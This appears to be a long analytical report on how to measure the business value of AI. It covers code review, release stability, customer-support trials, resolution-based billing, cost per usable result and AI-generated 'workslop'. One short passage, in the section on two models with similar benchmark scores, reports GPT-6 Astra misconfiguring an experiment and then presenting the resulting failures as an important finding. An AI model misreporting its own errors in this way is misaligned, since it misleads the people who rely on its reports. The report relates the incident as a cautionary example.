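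An obvious remedy is to have AI review the code too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared the outcomes of human and AI review for pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict. Developers merged 68% of the 1,176 on which only humans had commented and 45% of the 281 on which only AI reviewers had. They closed 22% of the human-reviewed group and 35% of the AI-reviewed group without merging.

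The researchers attribute the gap to poor comments. They examined 98 pull requests that developers had abandoned after an AI-only review, looking for comments about serious matters such as crashes, security or design. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments were about such matters. But the researchers did not examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as poor. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that maintainers comment on changes that interest them, so a pull request that no human has discussed may be one that nobody wanted, however good the AI's review.

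The study therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers cause failure, and it predates the strongest current models. But it gives managers a reason to distrust review counts as a metric. If an AI reviewer leaves ten comments on every pull request, recorded review activity rises sharply whether or not anyone learns from the comments. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend using AI for narrow checks, such as security flaws, and keeping human approval before a merge.

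### Releases and failures

DORA's surveys are the best-known evidence on what happens after code is merged. In 2024 they linked AI use to lower throughput (how quickly and how often teams release changes) and more instability (how often releases fail or need unplanned fixes). In 2025 they linked it to higher throughput, but still to more instability (RedMonk, 2025, compares the two reports). DORA's explanation is that teams have adapted to move faster, but their testing and release systems have not caught up.

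This fits the idea that AI moves the bottleneck from writing code to checking it, but it is weak evidence of cause and effect. The 2025 results come from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals about their own teams, and teams that release carelessly may also adopt AI sooner. Such a survey can't support DORA's causal wording that AI "improves" throughput and "increases" instability.

The link is an average, and DORA describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths and weaknesses an organization already has. In a pilot at Adidas described in its report, teams that could independently test and release their part of the software reported gains of 20% to 30% in commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. Teams whose work depended on the company's central planning system saw little or no gain. The tools were presumably much the same, so the difference probably came from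 how long developers had to wait to find out whether their code worked.

The 2025 survey is also becoming outdated. In an interview with Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, technology journalist Jennifer Riggins points out that 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with an AI agent. Google has stopped running the annual survey, so no 2026 edition will show whether agents changed the results. DORA's other work continues, according to Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering teams.

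DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats throughput as a source of value, because customers get features sooner, and instability as a cost, because failures interrupt revenue and cause rework. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes the report's sample calculation, in which additional downtime costs a company $344,000. The figure is based on an assumed, not measured, rise in the change fail rate from 5% to 6% after AI adoption, so a company that uses the calculator should enter its own failure records.

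Telemetry, the data that a company's tools record automatically, avoids the problem of self-reporting. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* summarizes the firm's own telemetry study, which found that AI coding assistants were associated with 98% more merged pull requests but only 21% more completed tasks, or about 1.6 times as many pull requests per task. A company that measured output by merged pull requests would therefore have reported a gain more than four times as large as one that counted completed tasks. Organizational delivery metrics stayed flat. Faros sells tools for analyzing engineering data, so it benefits if customers believe that simple counts mislead them.

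InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the rise in merged changes led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls. The company changed its testing, monitoring, automated maintenance, and ability to withdraw faulty releases. Even if the failure rate stays the same, twice as many changes mean twice as many failures to detect and undo. Any estimate of the additional code's value should therefore include the cost of those controls.

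None of this evidence directly measures the effect on customers. DORA does ask about product performance, including whether a product helps people accomplish important tasks, but the people who build the product give the answers. Coelho's interview also quotes Anthropic as saying it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. Riggins first wondered what all those changes were for, since users can absorb only so many changes to the products they rely on.

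## Customer service: speed, ratings and solved problems

Customer support is a good place to find out whether faster work is also better. Some customers rate the service, and many whose problem persists come back within days. Support departments therefore hear from customers much sooner than software companies, which often cannot tell whether customers wanted a change.

### Five metrics of a support operation

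Handle time is how long an agent spends on a contact, such as a call or a chat. Contacts resolved per hour measures the agent's output, which depends on handle time, how many chats the agent handles at once and how many problems get solved. The deflection rate is the share of contacts that never reach a person. For customer ratings, companies usually ask customers to give one to five stars after the conversation. Repeat contact is the share of customers who return with the same problem within a set period.

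An agent can cut handle time by ending chats early, and ratings come only from the minority of customers who give one. Repeat contact is a better indicator of whether problems were solved, but it misses unsolved problems when customers give up and don't contact the company again.

Deflection is the easiest of the five measures to misread. Suppose a company hears from 1,000 customers each week, then replaces its help menu with a chatbot and makes its phone number harder to find.

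| Customers per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach a person | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, problem solved | 240 | 300 |
| Of these, gave up | 60 | 200 |
| Reach a person | 700 | 500 |
| Of these, problem solved | 630 | 450 |
| All problems solved | 870 | 750 |

Deflection rises from 30% to 50%, and the company needs fewer agents. The chatbot solves more problems than the menu did, but 120 fewer customers get help overall. The deflection rate still rises because the company counts the 200 customers who gave up the same way it counts those the chatbot helped. If half of those 200 try again the next day and give up again, the company records another 100 deflected contacts and the rate rises to 55%.

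Related counts can mislead in the same way. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a small randomized test of a new design for a conversational assistant. Replies that sent users to a human agent at their request fell from 5.6% to 3.1% of all replies, and replies that offered a human from 9.6% to 2.5%. Actual handoffs to humans barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%. The researchers found this reassuring because it suggests that customers who needed a person still got one. But a manager who tracked only the replies would have wrongly expected a saving in staff time.

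### An assistant for agents at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured speed, ratings and repeat contact. The participants were 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In early 2024, Alibaba chose 2,895 of them at random to receive an AI assistant for four weeks. The agents handled complaints about orders, mostly about refunds, by text chat and often dealt with two or three customers at once.

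The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and then a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. They used suggestions in only 21.5% of their chats, and almost 18% of agents never used one. The table therefore gives both the effect of having access and the effect of using suggestions in every chat rather than none. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

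| Measure | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Dissatisfied customers (one or two stars) | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points* | 0.0 points* |

The first two rows show that the percentage of time saved depends on which period is measured. Access to the assistant cut the time to identify a problem by about three seconds (7.9%) and the length of a chat, which was nearly eight minutes, by about five seconds (1.1%). A report that quoted only the first percentage would make the assistant sound seven times as effective as one that quoted only the second.

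Repeat contact did not change, and the estimate is precise enough that access to the assistant is unlikely to have raised or lowered it by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer stayed the same throughout the experiment. An assistant can help an agent explain the refund policy, but the agent still can't grant a refund that the policy forbids.

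Customers still had an easier time. When agents used the assistant, they replied 5.5% faster over the whole chat and sent more messages relative to the number the customer sent. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often just confirmed what the agent had said. Only about 15% of customers rated their chat, but access to the assistant did not change that share, so the higher ratings probably don't come from a change in who responded.

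The assistant slightly improved how customers experienced the service, but Alibaba would have missed this and concluded that the assistant did nothing if it had looked only at repeat contact. Ratings alone might have led the company to assume that agents were solving more problems.

### What happened to the best-rated agents

The averages combine very different results. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows effects of access, except in the use column.

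| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used AI | Chat duration | Rating | Dissatisfied customers | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | −21.5 points | 0.0 points* |
| Second | 25% | −1.6%* | +0.19 | −5.1 points | −0.1 points* |
| Third | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −2.1 points | −0.2 points* |
| Fourth | 18% | +0.3%* | −0.02* | +0.7 points* | −0.3 points* |
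| Highest fifth | 18% | +1.3%* | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

Agents in the highest fifth identified problems 3.9% faster, but their customers became less satisfied and slightly more likely to return for more help. A company that tracked only speed would have concluded that the assistant helped all agents.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how top agents divided their attention. Once it had shortened the opening of a chat, the agents seem to have turned to another customer and left the first one waiting. The logs fit this account. The assistant increased the time top agents spent away from a chat by 27%, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Time away in the closing stage rose by 31%, and the evidence for that is firmer. The agents' replies slowed by 9% overall and by 19% in the closing stage, but not in the opening stage, where the assistant was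 used. Repeat contact within ten minutes, which may well mean that the customer felt abandoned, rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later repeat contact barely changed.

The researchers also checked several other explanations. Top agents handled much the same kinds of problem as other agents, and the AI's diagnosis matched the agent's final record about as often for both groups. Top agents used suggestions less than half as often as the lowest fifth, so heavy reliance on bad advice is an unlikely cause. They did not take longer to decide whether to accept a suggestion, and they handled no more chats at once than top agents without the assistant.

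This makes disrupted workflow a plausible explanation, though Ni and colleagues don't claim it is proven. Another reason for caution is that agents who come top in one month include some who were lucky with their customers, and their ratings will tend to fall the next month whatever tools they have. To remove this effect, a study has to compare top agents who got the assistant with top agents who didn't. Ni and colleagues say that random assignment provides this comparison, but the adjustments listed for their regressions cover only each agent, each day and recent conditions such as workload, not how each fifth of agents changed over time.

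The raw ratings add to the doubt. Ratings for top agents with the assistant fell by 0.16, from 4.01 to 3.85, but the estimated effect is a drop of 0.28. This implies that ratings in the comparison group rose by about 0.12, which would be odd for agents picked for their high ratings. The rise looks more like the general improvement among all agents. Luck could exaggerate the gain in the lowest fifth for the same reason. It could also affect the workflow measures, because an agent who has a calm month will probably get better ratings and spend less time away from each chat. However, Ni and colleagues report that their results hold when they rank agents by speed instead of ratings, which luck in the ratings would not explain. Publishing the change in ratings for top agents without the assistant would help settle this.

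### Two studies of earlier assistants

The best-known study of AI in customer support found a much larger gain in speed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 agents at a large business-software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages from late 2020 through 2021. According to Sherwood News, the assistant used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and was trained on top agents' successful conversations. The published paper, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, reports that productivity rose 15% on average, with larger gains for novices.

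NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* shows that agents with the tool resolved about 3.2 problems an hour at the ten-month mark, compared with 2.6 for agents without it. This 23% gap overstates the tool's effect. CMSWire reports, from an earlier version of the paper, that agents who later used the tool were already handling 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. In the same version, the average chat shortened from about 40 minutes to 35 once agents had the tool, which alone would let them handle 14% more chats.

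Chats at Alibaba lasted about eight minutes and followed standard procedures, so the assistant there could save less time. A long technical conversation also gives a novice more chances to get stuck on something an experienced colleague would know.

The software company's tool was a clear success by resolutions per hour, but measures of how customers fared are more mixed. Ni and colleagues, comparing the two studies, note that Brynjolfsson and co-authors found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved. However, CBS News' *Can AI help customer service reps help customers better?* reports from the 2023 version of the study that customers' sentiment improved during the conversation and fewer of them asked for a manager. The tool was also associated with lower staff turnover. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores could have missed these changes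 and the 15% productivity gain.

Here too, the best agents gained least. They followed the AI's suggestions more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and co-authors also raise a longer-term risk that metrics of today's chats would not reveal: if top agents contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when new kinds of problem appear.

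Zhang and Narayandas's *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026) mainly measures how fast agents reply and how much customers' sentiment improves. A company gave its chat agents an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents got the tool on different dates, and none of the agent characteristics the researchers measured predicted who got it first. The data run from December 2020 to November 2021. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarizes the results for 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Replies became 22% faster, and messages showed more empathy and contained more information. The researchers estimate that a brand-new agent would reply about 70% faster with the tool, and that having it was equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

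One of the study's additional analyses split agents at 190 days of service. Sentiment clearly improved for newer agents, but the improvement for the others was too small to distinguish from zero. The improvement also depended on why the customer had made contact. Sentiment improved noticeably when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, because the tool helped agents find the reason and suggest alternatives. It barely improved for repeat complaints, many of which came from recurring faults, such as delivery problems, that a better-worded reply could not fix.

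Fast replies sometimes did harm. Customers who had just failed to get help from a chatbot suspected that a very quick reply came from another bot, and their sentiment improved when the human agent took longer. A manager who rewarded speed would have scored the quick chats highly. Tracking sentiment would have revealed the problem, but not whether a customer's delivery arrived.

### When AI handles the customer alone

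In the studies so far, a human agent decided what to send. In August 2024, Alibaba ran a second randomized trial in which an AI agent held the conversation itself while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and about 681,000 chats. Alibaba considered only 5.8% of the chats standardized enough for the AI.

In those eligible chats, average duration fell by 16.8% and repeat contact within seven days did not change, but ratings fell by 0.41 stars. The earlier assistant did not change repeat contact either, but customers liked the service slightly more with it and considerably less with the agent. A company that tracked only repeat contact would have judged the assistant and the agent equally good.

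Wang and colleagues then compared chats that AI had handled with similar chats handled entirely by humans. They sorted the AI chats by whether the AI finished alone and, if not, why a worker took over.

| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
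| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The first row is the strongest evidence against measuring only resolution. The AI finished these chats in about a third of the usual time, and customers came back no more often than after a human chat, but they rated the service almost one star lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the way the AI communicated.

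The bottom row probably exaggerates the damage done by AI. The software put chats in this group because the customer had become frustrated, and the matching cannot identify the human chats in which the same customer would have been just as frustrated. Even so, the workers who took over these chats wrote less and made less effort to find a solution than those who took over for other reasons. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that Alibaba kept for humans but seem to have been paid for AI-eligible chats only by the number they completed.

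Workers who supervised the AI also completed the chats they handled without it 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.09 stars higher on them, apparently because they had more attention to spare. Those chats made up 94% of the total, but ratings across all chats did not change significantly. An evaluation of only the AI's chats would have missed the improvement in the workers' other chats.

Newer systems handle far more of the work. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a referral program at the company T-Tech. In an eight-day randomized test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for T-Tech's older, scripted bot. Human operators also spent 30% less time per customer. Because closing a conversation may not solve the customer's problem, the researchers also tracked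 repeat contact within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

These two totals still do not show how many customers got a lasting solution from the AI. If both percentages refer to all conversations, the share that closed without a human and led to no repeat contact was between 52% and 71% for the new agent and between 29% and 63% for the old bot. The new agent probably did better, but the ranges overlap. The company could get exact figures by counting the conversations that meet both conditions.

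Expert reviewers gave stronger evidence of improvement. They found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. Their reviews also helped T-Tech choose between two versions of the agent. The versions closed similar shares of conversations without a human (84.4% and 82.2%), but reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the first version's conversations and 3.1% of the second's. Closure rates can miss such errors because a customer who believes wrong advice may close the chat satisfied.

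Cost figures have the same gap. In *CARE* (2026), replacing one AI support model with another at what appears to be a meal-delivery service cut the cost per service order by 70.5%. Customers seemed more satisfied with how the new model handled late deliveries and poor food, but less satisfied with how it handled refunds and compensation. There were few ratings for each type of problem, so these differences may be due to chance. The saving is therefore much more certain than the new model's effect on customers, which a company that needs loyal customers also has to know.

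### Who decides what counts as resolved

Some suppliers of automated agents charge for each resolved conversation instead of for licences or tokens. This ties payment more closely to organizational value, and the company no longer pays for conversations that the AI hands to a person. But the contract has to define "resolved", and whoever applies that definition largely determines how much the company pays.

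Under the simplest rule, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for a human. The supplier can count these conversations from its own logs, so in practice it decides which ones were resolved. Like the deflection rate, this count includes customers who gave up, and the company pays for them too. The rule also gives the supplier an incentive to make a human hard to reach.

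Suppose a supplier charges $1 per resolution and counts a conversation as resolved if it ends without the customer asking for a human. If its AI agent handles 10,000 conversations and 7,000 end that way, the company pays $7,000. But if 1,500 of those 7,000 customers return with the same problem within three days and another 500 give up, the agent has solved 5,000 problems at $1.40 each. The company may also pay a second time for the 1,500 who return.

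If a supplier charged only when a customer confirmed that the answer helped, companies would not pay for chats where the customer said nothing. But many satisfied customers would never click to confirm. Fewer than one in five customers rated their chats in either Alibaba experiment. The supplier would have to raise its price to make up for the satisfied customers who didn't confirm.

Under a third rule, the company pays only if the customer does not return within a set period. In the example, excluding repeat contacts within three days would cut the bill to $5,500, although the company would still pay for the 500 customers who gave up. A ten-minute period would catch a customer whose agent disappeared mid-conversation, but not one whose promised refund fails to arrive. A month would catch more failures, but it would also count some similar new problems as repeats. A strict rule can also lead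 the supplier to pass every difficult case to a human, which lowers the supplier's bill but raises the company's staff costs.

If a customer abandons the chatbot and telephones the next morning, the supplier may log the chat as a success, and only the company can connect it to the call. A company that pays per resolution therefore needs its own record of repeat contacts across chat, email and telephone, and should have someone review a random sample of the conversations the supplier has billed.

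## Quality, checking and the full cost of a finished task

A supplier that charges $1 per resolved conversation can cost $1.40 per solved problem, as in the example above. Other AI-assisted work has similar hidden costs, which are often larger. A model may draft a contract or analyze a spreadsheet for less than a dollar, but somebody has to read the result, send it back if it is bad, and deal with the consequences if a mistake gets through.

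### The cost of a usable result

Suppose a company uses AI to prepare price quotes for customers. Let a be the AI cost per attempt and r the cost of an employee's time to check the quote. The acceptance rate, p, is the share of attempts that pass this check. Some accepted quotes still contain an error, such as a missing item that the company then has to supply for free. Let f be the share of accepted quotes that fail in this way, and L the average loss when one does. A usable quote then costs, on average,

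(a + r)/p + fL.

The company pays for AI and checking on every attempt, and it needs 1/p attempts on average to get one that passes. The last term spreads the cost of later failures over all accepted quotes.

If an attempt costs $0.50, a check costs $6, 65% of attempts pass, and 2% of accepted quotes fail at a cost of $400 each, the total is

($0.50 + $6)/0.65 + 0.02 × $400 = $10 + $8 = $18.

An employee can prepare the quote without AI for $15, including checking. Only 0.5% of those quotes fail, which adds an average of $2 per quote. The total is $17, or $1 less than with AI. A manager who compared only the cost per task, $0.50 with AI and $15 without, would think AI saved 97%.

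Each row of the table changes one number and keeps the rest.

| Change | Cost with AI | Cost with a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18.00 | $17.00 |
| The AI is free | $17.23 | $17.00 |
| A check costs $5 | $16.46 | $17.00 |
| 75% of attempts pass | $16.67 | $17.00 |
| 1.5% of accepted AI quotes fail | $16.00 | $17.00 |
| A failure costs $300 | $16.00 | $16.50 |
| A failure costs $1,000 | $30.00 | $20.00 |

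AI becomes cheaper than the person if a check costs less than $5.35, more than 72% of attempts pass, fewer than 1.75% of accepted quotes fail, or a failure costs less than $333. A lower AI price would not be enough on its own, because the person would still be 23 cents cheaper if the AI were free. A token budget would therefore make very little difference here.

Stopping the checks would save $6 per attempt, but AI would then cost less than the person only if fewer than about 4% of unchecked quotes failed. Since 35% of attempts currently don't pass, that seems unlikely unless the checker mostly rejects quotes for harmless faults.

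The acceptance rate can also rise because checking becomes less careful. If a hurried employee starts passing 80% of quotes, the cost of AI and review per accepted quote falls from $10 to $8.13. But if 3% of accepted quotes now fail, the full cost rises to $20.13. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defines cost per successful task as total cost, including retries and human review, divided by the number of tasks that met the quality bar. In the example, a company that counted only AI and review costs would see this figure improve. Rike and Buchanan's newsletter article *Token-to-Work Efficiency Only Works When You Decide What Counts as Work* (2026), which reports Friar's definition, warns that a team can raise its efficiency score by loosening its acceptance checks unless somebody audits them. Some metrics involve no check at all. The software company Salesforce counts AI output in "agentic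 work units", which according to one industry analyst include work in which the agent got the answer wrong.

The formula assumes that the company keeps trying until a quote passes, which is unrealistic if the model will repeat the mistake. But the same comparison with a person applies if an employee takes over after one rejected attempt. The average cost is then $6.50 for the attempt, plus 0.65 × $8 for later failures, plus 0.35 × $17 for the quotes the employee prepares, for a total of $17.65. Trying AI first still saves money exactly when (a + r)/p + fL is lower than the person's full cost.

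Repairing a rejected quote may be cheaper than starting again. If a repair costs c and repaired quotes fail as often as the others, the cost is a + r + (1 − p)c + fL. In the example, AI is the cheaper option if an employee can repair a rejected quote for less than about $7.

An average acceptance rate can also hide a good use of AI. Suppose half the quotes are standard and 95% of them pass, while the other half are unusual and 35% pass. The average is still 65%. With the same failure rate for both, AI costs $14.84 for a standard quote and $26.57 for an unusual one. If the company can tell the two kinds apart beforehand, it can give AI the standard quotes and people the rest, at an average cost of $15.92 per quote.

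### How often a client would accept the work

Benchmarks usually measure whether a model gets a well-defined answer right, not whether a customer would pay for the work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the second. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who sold them examples of past work, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project included the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

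An AI agent receives the brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the cost per attempt had stayed the same, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would have made each accepted project about 94% cheaper. A company that tested AI on such work in late 2025 and rejected it has reason to test it again.

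The cost per attempt may have changed, though. In the tests behind the July results, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from the setup rather than the models.

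The center allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If every project had used its full budget, Fable 5, which succeeded on 15.8% of projects, would have cost about $950 per accepted project. Claude Opus 4.8, which has cheaper tokens and succeeded on 8.3%, would have cost about $600. These estimates are upper limits, because the center set the budgets so that most projects would finish below them, but they show that the model with the highest acceptance rate does not necessarily have the lowest cost per accepted project. The estimates also leave out the cost of checking, which is high when a reviewer has to open a 3D model and inspect its geometry.

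On this index, success rates did not fall as the time a professional needed rose, so a manager would not have done better by giving AI only the short jobs. The agents could not do some jobs that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some that would take a person hours.

Individual companies can expect acceptance rates far above or below 41.3%. The index contains a lot of design, audio and video work, so it provides little evidence about legal memos or sales reports. It also excludes projects that require talking to the client, and an agent that fails at first might succeed after one round of client comments.

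### What an automated checker misses

At $6 a check, the quoting company spends 12 times as much on checking as on AI, so it has a reason to automate the checks. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an AI judge that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The center adjusted the judge until it matched human evaluators on older models, which had succeeded on 3.3% of projects, and then used it on two newer models.

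| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Human evaluators had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. In the formula, the automated judge lowers r and appears to raise p, but it does so by letting f rise to more than half. One GPT-5.5 project included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and a judge that looked only at the picture would have missed that the actual 3D model was crude.

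The judge did rank the models almost correctly, so it may be useful as a filter before human review. At a success rate of 6.25%, a reviewer who checks everything has to look at an average of 16 projects to find one acceptable project. If the judge discards only bad work, the reviewer has to look at about three. The reviewer saves less time if the judge also discards good work, so a company should have people check a sample of the projects the judge rejects.

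### Two models with similar benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded six models by hand against the standard the group expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. A company choosing between them by that index would have had no reason to expect a 17-point difference on this kind of work.

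Yet neither model fully met the standard on any task, so by a strict count both have an acceptance rate of zero. The difference between them matters only if a person will repair the work. An 82% draft probably needs fewer repairs than a 65% draft, but the percentages don't show how much time that saves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round of tests and notes that models may earn their points on the easier requirements and leave the hard ones to a person.

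One mistake in that round shows why repair can take a lot of work. Asked to run a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The reviewer has to understand the experiment well enough to notice the mistake, and then someone has to rerun it. In early 2026, Epoch AI had found that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked acceptable but had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch than repaired it.

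Epoch's results also look worse for AI than its staff's overall experience. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that the earlier round had 11 tasks and that Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep showing a low acceptance rate, however much work the organization has already handed over to AI.

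### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

Companies often compare models by their listed prices. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But a model with lower token prices may use many more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of eight models with their actual costs on 12 sets of tasks. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more.

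The main cause of these price reversals is thinking tokens, the text that a model produces while it reasons and that customers pay for but usually don't see. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same math competition question, and both answered correctly. GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash's tokens were only $3 per million, but it produced 12,335 of them, nearly all for thinking, so its answer cost 3.7 cents. When the researchers left out the cost of thinking tokens, the number of price reversals fell by 70%.

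That version found reversals in only 21.8% of comparisons. The later version added tasks in which agents work through many steps, and some models needed ten times as many steps as others. In the paper's most extreme case, the model with the lower listed price cost 28 times as much, but this is less informative because not all the models seem to have used extended thinking. Among those that did, the earlier version gives an example in which the model with the lower listed price cost 6.2 times as much.

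Costs also vary when the same model answers the same question again, and one run used up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens as another. A company therefore needs many runs to estimate a, and it should run its own tasks because the ranking of models by cost changed between sets of tasks.

As *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out, Chen and colleagues analyzed cost separately from quality, so their results don't show which model costs less per correct answer. A model that thinks longer may be right more often. Rike and Buchanan describe a test that combined cost and quality, run by Arize and Fireworks, two companies that sell related products. Across 2,400 agent runs with ten models, the AI cost per successful task ranged from $0.054 to $1.233. The cheapest model succeeded on 33% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 67% at $0.636 per success.

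Counting only the cost of the AI, the cheapest model appears to offer almost 12 times the value for money of GPT-5.5. The ranking changes if a person has to check each attempt, at $6 per check as in the earlier example.

| | Cheapest model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cost per success | $0.05 | $0.64 |
| Attempts to check per success | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Checking cost per success, at $6 each | $18.18 | $8.96 |
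| Total | $18.24 | $9.59 |

GPT-5.5 is the better buy whenever a check costs more than about 38 cents, or 34 seconds of someone's time at $40 an hour. The cheapest model makes sense only where checking is nearly free, for example when a program can test the answer.

The network company Cloudflare tracked both the cost and the usefulness of its AI code reviewer. Rike and Buchanan report that Cloudflare cut the average cost of a review to $0.77, from $2.43 in the two most expensive weeks. The number of findings that developers acted on fell slightly, from 145 to 132 per 1,000 reviews, so the AI cost of each useful finding fell from about $17 to $6. The share of serious findings that developers acted on rose from 34% to 59%. Since the number of useful findings did not rise, the reviewer was probably raising fewer findings that developers ignored, which should also save them some reading. These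 calculations are rough because the quality figures cover only one part of the reviewer.

### Work that lands on colleagues

The work of checking AI output often falls to someone other than the person who used AI. An employee may save 30 minutes by having AI write a report and sending it on without reading it closely. If one such report in four takes a colleague two hours to correct, the average loss is 30 minutes per report, which cancels the saving. But the employee's usage survey still shows 30 minutes saved, and nobody records the colleague's two hours.

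*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its popular name, "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver," the researchers write in a passage quoted by Gizmodo.

Researchers from Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* says that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. It puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study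 finds* adds that respondents thought 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop.

The monthly cost of $186 per person matches the annual cost of $9 million for 10,000 people only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average over all employees about $74 a month. If it applied to all 10,000, the total would be $22 million a year.

The number of incidents implied by the $186 is also hard to reconcile with the 15.4% rate. At an assumed $40 an hour, $186 a month pays for less than five hours, or little more than two incidents at about two hours each. Someone who receives 100 emails and documents a month would get about 15 pieces of workslop at the reported rate. Either most of these take far less than two hours to deal with, or respondents used a broader definition for one question than for another.

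A larger weakness of the design is that all the figures come from recipients' impressions. Recipients had to guess whether AI had written something, and some may have blamed AI for a colleague's ordinary bad writing. They also estimated the lost time from memory, which is no more reliable than estimating saved time. People sent each other empty memos long before AI, but the survey doesn't estimate how much time workers would have lost without AI. It also doesn't subtract the time recipients save when AI makes a colleague's report clearer.

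BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem. Its infographic about the survey promotes its platform as a way to turn "AI investments into real performance gains". The survey is good evidence that many office workers feel they receive bad AI-generated work, but the $9 million is not a measured loss.

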